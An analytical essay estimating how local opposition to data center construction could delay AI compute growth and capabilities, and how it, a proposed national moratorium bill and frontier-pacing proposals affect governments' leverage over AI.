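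Opposition could still move some capacity abroad. A company that already has a licensed site in Abu Dhabi might expand it if several American states froze permits at once. But Stargate UAE's first gigawatt and Humain's existing pipeline would not count as replacements for blocked American capacity, because the companies had already planned both. In 2028, foreign sites could probably open at most a few hundred extra megawatts because of American refusals. By the early 2030s, that could rise to several gigawatts if the Gulf is at peace, Washington approves the chip exports, and Canada and the Nordic countries want the data centers.

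## What lost capacity would mean for AI timelines

Two formulas turn refused gigawatts into months of delay. The lost fraction, f, is the share of a year's new capacity that opposition removes after developers have replaced what they can:

f = C × b × a × (1 − r) / K

| Symbol | Meaning | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Capacity cancelled in a year | 14 GW | 14 GW |
| b | Chance that a cancelled project would otherwise have opened | 0.5 | 0.8 |
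| a | Share of the loss due to opposition, not other problems | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| r | Replacement share | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| K | Capacity planned to open in a year | 16 GW | 16 GW |
| f | Lost fraction | 9% | 44% |

C is four times Heatmap's 3.5 GW for the first quarter of 2026, and K is Sightline's figure for capacity due to open worldwide in 2026. The values of b, a and r are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

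The second formula gives the delay. Suppose compute multiplies by G each year, and a company always has only 1 − f of what it would have had. It reaches any given level of compute d years late, where d is the time that growth takes to make up the missing share:

(1 − f) × G^d = 1, so d = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln G

With G at 2.5, Epoch AI's estimate for the computing power of AI chips sold, the two cases come out as follows:

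Mild: f = 14 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 16 = 0.092, so d = 0.105 years, or 1.3 months

Severe: f = 14 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 / 16 = 0.441, so d = 0.635 years, or 7.6 months

The replacement share accounts for more of the gap between the cases than either a or b, and it has the least evidence behind it. Even the mild case may be too pessimistic about b. If only a tenth of the cancelled projects would have opened, as Peter Freed's estimate suggests, the delay falls to about a week. Both cases also assume that powered buildings, rather than chips, limit the growth of compute.

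### Why 16 GW is the wrong year's total

The formula divides the capacity cancelled in 2026 by the capacity due in 2026, but most of the cancelled projects would have opened in 2028 or later, when K should be much larger. Goldman Sachs' figures imply that the United States will add about 60% more capacity in 2026 than in 2025. Two more years of growth at that rate would raise K from 16 GW to about 41 GW. In the mild case, the loss would then fall to 3.6% and the delay would shorten to about two weeks. In the severe case, the loss would fall to 17% and the delay to about two and a half months.

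The original delays would still apply in 2028 if cancellations grew as fast as construction. Cancellations might be growing faster, since Heatmap's dollar total for the third quarter was about three times its first-quarter total. Some of that increase may come from a change in how Heatmap values projects.

The delay formula also assumes that opposition removes the same share of new capacity every year. A loss in a single year has a smaller effect. When compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's additions make up 60% of the year-end total, so losing 44% of them lowers the total by about 26% and sets compute back by four months. A year later, if nothing more is lost, the setback has shrunk to about six weeks, because the missing capacity is a smaller part of a larger total.

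Slower growth would lengthen the delay, because companies would need more time to make up the same shortfall. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, a lasting loss of 9% would cause a delay of 2.9 months, and a loss of 44% a delay of 17 months.

### Longer lead times

Epoch AI expects growth in AI compute to slow because larger projects have longer lead times, which has little to do with local opposition. Lead time is the period between planning an AI project and deploying the result. A company can rent a small amount of compute almost at once, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Building a large data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

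Investors' caution makes delays worse. They don't know how much money a much larger system will earn, so they pay for one expansion, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next. The longer each expansion takes, the longer they wait before committing more. Epoch AI starts from 2025, when OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Longer lead times would push that to around 2035.

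Local fights could add to this delay. If a rezoning dispute makes an expansion open a year late, investors may also make their next decision a year late, which would delay campuses that no county refused. The formula for f leaves out this effect because it includes only cancelled projects. But the largest cloud companies don't seem to wait for one campus to open before committing to the next, since they have already signed leases on many that haven't opened.

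Spending hasn't slowed yet, either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Some of that growth may reflect higher chip prices, so growth in the amount of computing each company gets could still have slowed.

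### Whether AI slows as much as compute does

The compute delays described above would also delay AI progress if AI's abilities depended on compute alone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) roughly assumes this. The paper studies the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

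Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is the compute that trains the model (not the cancelled capacity above), and A measures how efficiently the training methods use it. The second equation describes how researchers improve those methods, which requires compute for experiments, E. The parameter β accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. After a while, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. More compute therefore allows both larger training runs and more experiments to make training more efficient.

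Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, in their model, this makes the growth of one proportional to the growth of the other. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Delaying the whole path of compute by 1.3 months would likewise delay the time horizon by 1.3 months, apart from a short adjustment.

They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. A linear fit of log time horizon against log compute explained about 91% of the variation within each model-and-test combination. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

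A lasting slowdown in growth would delay AI milestones far more than a constant loss of capacity. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the model, an AI that can do a month-long task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows.

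Opposition would have to keep increasing to slow the growth of compute for several years. If it cut growth from 2.5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, five years of progress would take about 5.8 years in this model. Companies would have 12% less compute than planned after one year, 23% less after two and 47% less after five. A steady number of refusals wouldn't cause that growing shortfall while the rest of the industry kept expanding.

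The model's main weakness is its assumption that researchers, human or artificial, don't limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a burst of progress in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without more compute. Recent trends also fit the model poorly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the shift coming in April 2024. Meanwhile, annual growth in chip sales had fallen from roughly sixfold to 2.5-fold. Chip sales aren't the same as one company's research compute, but if progress simply followed compute, it should probably have slowed.

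Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to how well it did. That training also needs compute, so the acceleration shows that companies found a better use for their chips but still need them.

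### What Kaplan's figures imply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders rare information about how much compute a leading company's models need. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that produce more capable models with the same compute.

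That is a small amount of compute for today's campuses. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and that training uses about 30% of that. At those rates, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 would perform 10^26 operations in under three days. According to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. The claim covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could have used much more.

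A county that refuses a campus is very unlikely to stop a company from training a model like these, but the company would have less compute for everything else, such as experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes compute as a resource for developing more capable models.

AI models can become more capable without a bigger first stage of training, called pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Radar Digital reports that three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss (their error in predicting unseen text) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Reinforcement learning can explain such gains.

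The first stage has also been improving quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that a logarithmic version of this error has been falling about seven times faster at OpenAI since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The supply of chips didn't change that sharply, though OpenAI could have moved more of its compute into pretraining. Radar Digital notes that measures of the models' capabilities haven't accelerated to match.

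Better methods shorten the delay from lost compute if they keep improving at the same rate without it. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training methods become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. Compute and methods together would then grow 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75-fold a year, so companies would make up a shortfall much sooner:

| | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Methods slow down along with compute | 1.3 months | 7.6 months |
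| Methods keep improving at the same rate | 0.5 months | 3.2 months |

The truth probably lies between the two rows, and where it lies depends on how much researchers need compute to find better methods.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which might seem to make compute less important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) concludes from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's models are now improving at least twice as fast as they did at their best sustained pace before AI contributed much.

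AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but somebody still has to run the experiment. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster researchers therefore shift the pressure to hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how the two inputs combine:

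software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labor and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%. If compute also doubles, progress becomes twice as fast. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company with faster researchers would also buy more compute to test their ideas, and that the extra compute accounts for part of the acceleration. With equal growth in both inputs, AI's share would be 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

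By a rough estimate from the same equation, refusals that cut research compute by 9% would slow software progress by about 4%, and a 44% cut would slow it by 23%. To make up for the larger cut, a company would need about 60% more research labor. AI systems could provide that labor, but they run on the same chips.

The exponents are guesses, and they matter a lot. If AI researchers become good at choosing which experiments to run, or can learn enough from small ones, compute will matter less than an exponent of 0.45 implies. Small experiments have a limit, though, because some methods bring large gains only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a large one four times as efficient. Davidson accepts that such methods make runaway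 software progress less likely, but thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

Timing may matter more than any of these exponents. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. The refusals of 2026 mostly affect capacity due in 2028 or later. If AI matches experts in every field in 2027, the refusals will have come too late to delay that milestone, though they could still limit how many copies of such a system companies can run afterward. If the date is 2030, the severe case could delay it by some months, while any delay in the mild case would be smaller than the forecast's uncertainty.

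### Who is squeezed first

A company with less compute than it wanted can give training a larger share of what it has. Epoch AI expects that this could keep its training runs growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if its total compute grows more slowly. Refusals could therefore reduce total compute for a while without slowing the largest training runs.

How long this works depends on how a company divides its compute now. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example:

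| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The numbers are illustrative and don't add up to 100 because of rounding. A company that divided its capacity this way could absorb a 9% loss by serving about half as many customers, with no effect on its main research. With a 44% loss, it would have to cut that research by about an eighth even if it gave up everything else in the table.

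Companies can't neglect customers for long, because customers pay for the chips. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, has been growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. A company that turned away paying customers to protect its research would have less money for its next campus and might lose those customers to a competitor.

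Free users are therefore likely to notice a shortage first, through tighter limits and slower or weaker models. Customers on cheap plans would be next, as prices rise, followed by startups and university researchers who rent chips and can't outbid the big companies. Safety work is also at risk because a company in a race may find it easier to cut than the research that makes its models more capable, though cutting it would save little compute in Larsen and Dean's example. There is little direct evidence of what companies give up in a shortage, so this order is a guess based on who pays and who can wait.

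The fastest-growing AI companies are the most exposed to delays in building data center campuses. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending does, three-quarters of the compute it has at the end of a year was added during that year. At threefold growth, the share is two-thirds. A company whose campuses are late therefore soon has much less compute than it planned, unless it can rent from someone else.

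### The argument that moratoriums freeze only half the stack

Some supporters of data center moratoriums concede that these would restrict only part of what makes AI capable. They describe AI as a stack of six layers:

1. Training the basic model on a large body of text
2. Further training to make it useful
3. Computing time for each answer
4. The software that lets a model use tools and act as an agent
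5. The instructions and information a model receives for a task
6. Outside services and data that suit AI agents

A shortage of data centers directly affects the first three. The other three are mostly ordinary software, text and ideas, so companies could still improve them during a moratorium, and people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because the upper layers also use compute. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, and a reliable program checks its work. Allowing one retry after a failure raises the success rate to 75% if the attempts are independent, but the agent then makes 1.5 attempts per task on average. Teams of agents working in parallel use even more compute. When compute is scarce, these methods become expensive, and so do the trials developers run to improve them. The "half" in the argument is also a share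 of the layers rather than of the gains, and nobody knows how much progress the upper three could deliver with a fixed model.

American moratoriums also don't freeze the lower three layers, because owners of existing campuses can install better chips. Epoch AI's growth rates for the record-holding sites imply that compute per watt rises by about 40% a year. A company that couldn't add power could still increase its compute by replacing old chips, as long as it could buy new ones.

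### The risk of a sudden catch-up

A pause in building could also lead to a burst of progress once it ends. While campuses wait for approval, researchers would still find better methods and chipmakers would still improve their designs. If a lot of capacity then opened within a few months, companies could try these advances on much larger systems, leaving them and everyone else less time to test the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar concern at Anthropic about a limit on pretraining. Companies could use the wait to find better training methods, and they would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

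The size of the jump depends on how much compute was missing. If a company regained the whole shortfall in one year, its compute would grow 2.75-fold that year in the mild case and about 4.5-fold in the severe case, instead of 2.5-fold. It would end up with as much compute as it would have had without the opposition, but more of the growth would have come in that last year.

Local opposition seems unlikely to cause a jump as large as the severe case. Moratoriums end on different dates in different places, and developers still have to get permits and build afterward. The same shortages of transformers and electricians would spread out the openings of new data centers. A shortage of compute also slows the experiments that produce new methods, so fewer new methods would be ready to use when the data centers opened.

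A delayed power line poses a greater risk of a sudden jump in AI capabilities than a delayed rezoning, because developers could finish several campuses while waiting for the line and start operating them soon after it opens. A jump could also follow if companies kept buying chips during a pause and stored them. However, chips lose value quickly, and a company with spare chips would usually do better to install them in another state or country. Methods that work well only at large scale would make the jump larger, because researchers wouldn't see their full benefit until the big machines were running.

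## How opposition changes governments' leverage over AI

Local opposition can change how much control governments have over AI, even if it delays AI by only weeks or months, because it affects where companies put their chips and which officials know about them. Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on the chips and data centers it needs.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

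Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy the file in minutes, but chips are much harder to get. Their supply depends on Nvidia, TSMC and a single Dutch company, ASML, which makes the machines that print their finest features. A government can therefore count chips as they leave the factory and, with the help of a few companies, stop a buyer from getting more. Frontier companies also put tens of thousands of chips in one place, and the buildings and cooling equipment are visible from space.

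Each use of this leverage requires different information:

| Measure | What the government has to know |
|---|---|
| Reporting rule | Who owns large groups of chips, and where they are |
| Customer checks | Who rents large amounts of compute from cloud companies |
| Export license | Who will receive the chips, and in which country |
| Limit on training | How much compute a company spends on one model |
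| Verified pause | Whether anyone is still doing training they agreed to stop |

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A verified pause is the most demanding measure. Governments would first have to agree on which training to stop. They would then compare factory and sales records with inspections of data centers to check that no large group of chips was missing. Finally, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and high electricity use shows only that they are busy. Inspectors would need access to the operator's records, or tamper-resistant monitoring devices that researchers are still developing.

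Better training methods make all of this harder. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A 50 MW data center as efficient as Colossus 2 could do that much in about 12 weeks:

50 MW ÷ 1.3 for cooling and other overhead ≈ 38 MW of computing equipment

38 MW × 1,200 H100-equivalents per MW ≈ 46,000 H100-equivalents

10^26 ÷ (46,000 × 3 × 10^14 operations a second) ≈ 84 days

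A rule that covered only gigawatt campuses could therefore miss the training of a very capable model. It would still cover most of the compute a frontier company needs, because experiments and serving customers take far more than one training run.

### How each way around a refusal affects control

If a company builds in Abu Dhabi instead of the United States, the UAE's government gains direct power over the chips. It can inspect the site, cut off its electricity or seize it. Washington has the most leverage before delivery, when it can make an export license conditional on security measures and reports. Afterward, it can withhold replacement chips, and an American operator must still obey American law. Canada is a closer ally, but exports there usually don't need a license, so Washington would have fewer chances to set terms in advance.

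Spreading frontier compute across more countries also complicates an international pause, because each new host would have to join the agreement or at least admit inspectors. The effect should be small for now, since local opposition in the United States will probably move at most a few hundred megawatts of computing capacity abroad by 2028.

Within the United States, opposition gives developers reasons to build both smaller and larger sites. Size thresholds could encourage them to build small. In New York, for example, a developer can avoid the governor's permit freeze by staying below 50 MW. But each small site needs its own local approval, which favors fewer, larger sites. Twenty 50 MW sites would be harder to find than one 1 GW campus and easier to mistake for ordinary cloud data centers, although governments can demand sales records that the public never sees.

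A self-powered campus doesn't file a connection request with the utility, but it can still be found because it needs a gas supply, air permits and rows of turbines. Opponents of Colossus 1 used aerial photographs to count its turbines before any of the turbines had a permit.

The federal government has more leverage over data centers on federal land because it is also the landlord. It could write inspections, chip counts or limits on training into a lease, and at Portsmouth those terms could cover more than 8 GW of computing for OpenAI. However, an administration that wants data centers built quickly has little reason to ask for such terms, and a later one may be unable to add them to a 20-year lease. A government whose energy policy depends on a campus may also hesitate to shut it down.

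The local approval process makes information about projects public. Air permits list the generators, utility agreements give the megawatts, and hearings pressure developers to name the company behind a project. Official reviews can add more, as New Mexico's review of Project Jupiter's emissions did. A state law that removes local hearings could also remove some of this information.

Permits give governments incomplete information about data centers. Shell companies can hide the owner for months, and a zoning file rarely lists the chips or the models they will train. A new tenant can also move in without another vote.

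### Whether a town could put AI-safety terms in a permit

A town could ask a data center's operator to name its main tenants, report very large training runs, pass an outside security audit or have a plan for shutting down in an emergency. Whether the town could require these things depends on how closely they relate to land use.

Zoning mainly deals with a project's effects on its surroundings, such as traffic, noise and fire risk. Requiring guards or an emergency power switch fits that purpose fairly well, but requiring tests of whether models can help build biological weapons does not. Residents would face much the same danger from an AI disaster if the campus were in another state. Although the town could argue that the tests protect them, a developer would have a good chance of persuading a court that the town had exceeded its authority.

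The Constitution also limits what governments can demand in return for a permit. Since *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court has required governments that demand property to show that the demand is connected to the harm the project would cause. Later cases extended this rule to money and required the demand to be roughly proportional to the harm. A fee to pay for AI-safety research would probably fail that test. A reporting rule might not be subject to it, but companies could argue that the rule forced them to reveal trade secrets or burdened interstate commerce.

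States have broader powers, and a dispute over nuclear energy suggests how they might use them. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the California law because its purpose was economic. By analogy, a state might be able to block new data centers because of electricity costs even if Congress barred states from regulating AI safety.

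Congress hasn't overridden state AI laws, and proposals differ on how far it should go. In June 2026 one frontier developer proposed writing state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic (2026) proposed a narrower override that month, with states keeping full authority if there is no strong federal law.

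It is unclear whether any town or state has tried to put AI-safety conditions in a data center permit. No case is well known, but the published trackers count moratoriums and bans, so they could easily miss an unusual clause in one permit. The closest examples may be the temporary pauses that *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) describes as attempts to learn more about data centers' uses and impacts. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate AI developers, not their buildings.

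A town would have difficulty enforcing even a lawful condition, because its planning department can measure noise at the fence but can't tell what a model is learning. The developer could also go to the next county if the terms were expensive. Disclosure is a more realistic demand, because it costs the company little and the town can check some of the answers against utility records.

### The national moratorium bill

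Under a federal data center moratorium, developers could not avoid local opposition by moving to a friendlier county. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

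The bill's two sponsors emphasize different aims. In his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders describes the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez also mentions existential harm, but her statement begins with government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

The bill would apply to sites of any size that a company uses to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Connected sites under the same control would count as one, so a developer couldn't escape the rules by dividing a campus into small parcels.

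Unlike most local moratoriums, this bill would stop construction already underway, so it could affect campuses due in 2027. It would also stop upgrades. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, but it counts server racks as part of a data center, so replacing old chips with better ones would probably be illegal.

The freeze has no end date. Before lifting it, Congress would have to pass laws to ensure that:

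- the federal government reviews AI products and approves them as safe and effective before release;
- workers share in AI's economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centers don't raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject them.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. But a later Congress and president could repeal the whole act without meeting any of these conditions.

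The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, including existing ones. The reports would cover energy and water use, financing, noise and land agreements. Officials could also issue subpoenas and inspect sites. The reports would not have to include the number of chips, the main users or the models in training. Officials could estimate computing capacity from the energy figures, but anyone trying to verify limits on AI training would need more information.

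To discourage moves abroad, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, since their laws would have to protect workers and the environment and require reviews of AI products. The ban might therefore stop American companies from equipping data centers in Canada as well as the Gulf.

### The case for using it as a brake or a bargaining tool

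A national freeze on data center construction would slow the growth of AI compute much more than hundreds of local ones. It would block the usual ways of replacing a refused campus, including building in another state, using federal land and exporting the chips. It would also be easy to check, since satellite images can show whether construction has stopped. Checking a limit on training would require inspectors who understood what the machines were computing.

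Supporters can also use the bill as a threat to get companies to negotiate. At the rate in the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, a one-year delay would cost companies roughly $5.5 billion per gigawatt. To avoid that loss, they might accept strict safety testing.

Some AI-safety writers see the bill as a way to build a coalition. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for working with data center opponents. Its author doesn't think a moratorium is good policy but would tolerate parts of one in exchange for influence over a stronger movement against AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates underestimate public frustration with AI, and that hedged demands about future superintelligence attract few protesters.

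The bill is poorly designed for bargaining over safety alone. A company could accept every safety rule the bill's sponsors wanted and still be unable to build until Congress had also dealt with wages, subsidies, climate change and job losses. Those demands may help hold the coalition together, but they give AI companies less reason to offer a deal on safety.

### Objections to a construction freeze

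The freeze is a blunt tool because it treats a data center for medical research much like one that trains the most capable models. Supporters can argue that rules based on what a model does are harder to enforce and easier to evade. This argument is fair in an emergency but less convincing for a freeze that could last years.

Existing data centers would keep running, and companies could devote a larger share of them to research. The ban on upgrades would limit companies more than an ordinary construction freeze would, but the bill wouldn't stop any particular dangerous training run. Its condition about approving products before release also wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, including to build the next model.

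Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues from the left that moratoriums would probably worsen the concentration of wealth they are meant to prevent. For example, if computing became scarce, companies that already had large campuses could charge more for it, while new competitors couldn't build their own. The bill calls for sharing the wealth, but only in the laws that would end the freeze.

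The export ban would limit other countries' access to American hardware, but it wouldn't stop China from building data centers with its own chips. The bill quotes Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in support of slowing down. Both made their support conditional on other countries doing the same, and a moratorium that starts in the United States alone doesn't meet that condition.

AI-safety writers disagree most about the politics. Critics worry that a bill from two of the best-known progressives in Congress will make AI safety look like a left-wing cause, or tie it to exaggerated claims about data centers' water use. Republicans might then oppose safety rules they would otherwise have supported. Andy Masley, who writes against misconceptions about AI's environmental impact but worries about AI's dangers, thinks the backlash could get more people to think seriously about AI, but doubts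 it will help safety on its own.

Opposition to data centers already extends well beyond the left. Giella reports that 70% of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed AI data centers in their area. But voters can oppose a nearby campus without wanting a national freeze, and the cosponsors named by Ocasio-Cortez's office are all Democrats. Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* that even likely Democratic presidential candidates had avoided backing Sanders's push.

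When Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders announced their bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026)). The Democratic victory in November improves its chances of a hearing, but Trump could still veto it.

Sanders has since proposed restricting AI development directly. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill addresses the danger Sanders talks about most, whether or not data center construction continues.

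### Proposals that target frontier development

In a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow AI development without freezing construction. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, while competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research.

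A letter from AI staff asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared and later 1,171 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They don't demand an immediate slowdown or specify the tools for pacing AI, which could include chip tracking and inspections.

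In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of AI among democracies, and then seeking cooperation with rivals such as China. He argued that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but it outlines a law with five parts:

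1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, internal use or further training.
3. Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
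5. Further rules control how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much more capable model helps build its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. The company's wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

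These proposals differ from the moratorium in what they restrict and in how a restriction ends:

| | Moratorium bill | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Training, using and releasing frontier models |
| Applies to | Owners of all AI data centers | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Existing chips | Can keep running any model | Can't run work that regulators block |
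| How a restriction ends | Congress passes a law | A model meets the safety requirements, or a waiting period ends |

Amodei's approach is better aimed at dangerous models and would cover internal work that the moratorium bill does not. But it depends on regulators being able to judge how capable and safe a model is. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also questions whether Amodei should help set the pace when his company is leading the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's proposal to let states go beyond a federal law, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

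Local opposition may help these proposals more by influencing elections than by blocking data center campuses. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, said in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI and that Democrats seemed to be taking this seriously. Another academic expected Trump to veto whatever Democrats passed.

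Direct regulation would still need compute governance, because evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI can't find a company that never registered or check what a rival country is training. Amodei wants to keep chips and chipmaking machines out of China and to stop Chinese users from renting American data centers remotely. Enforcing those limits requires records of who owns the chips, where they are and who uses them.
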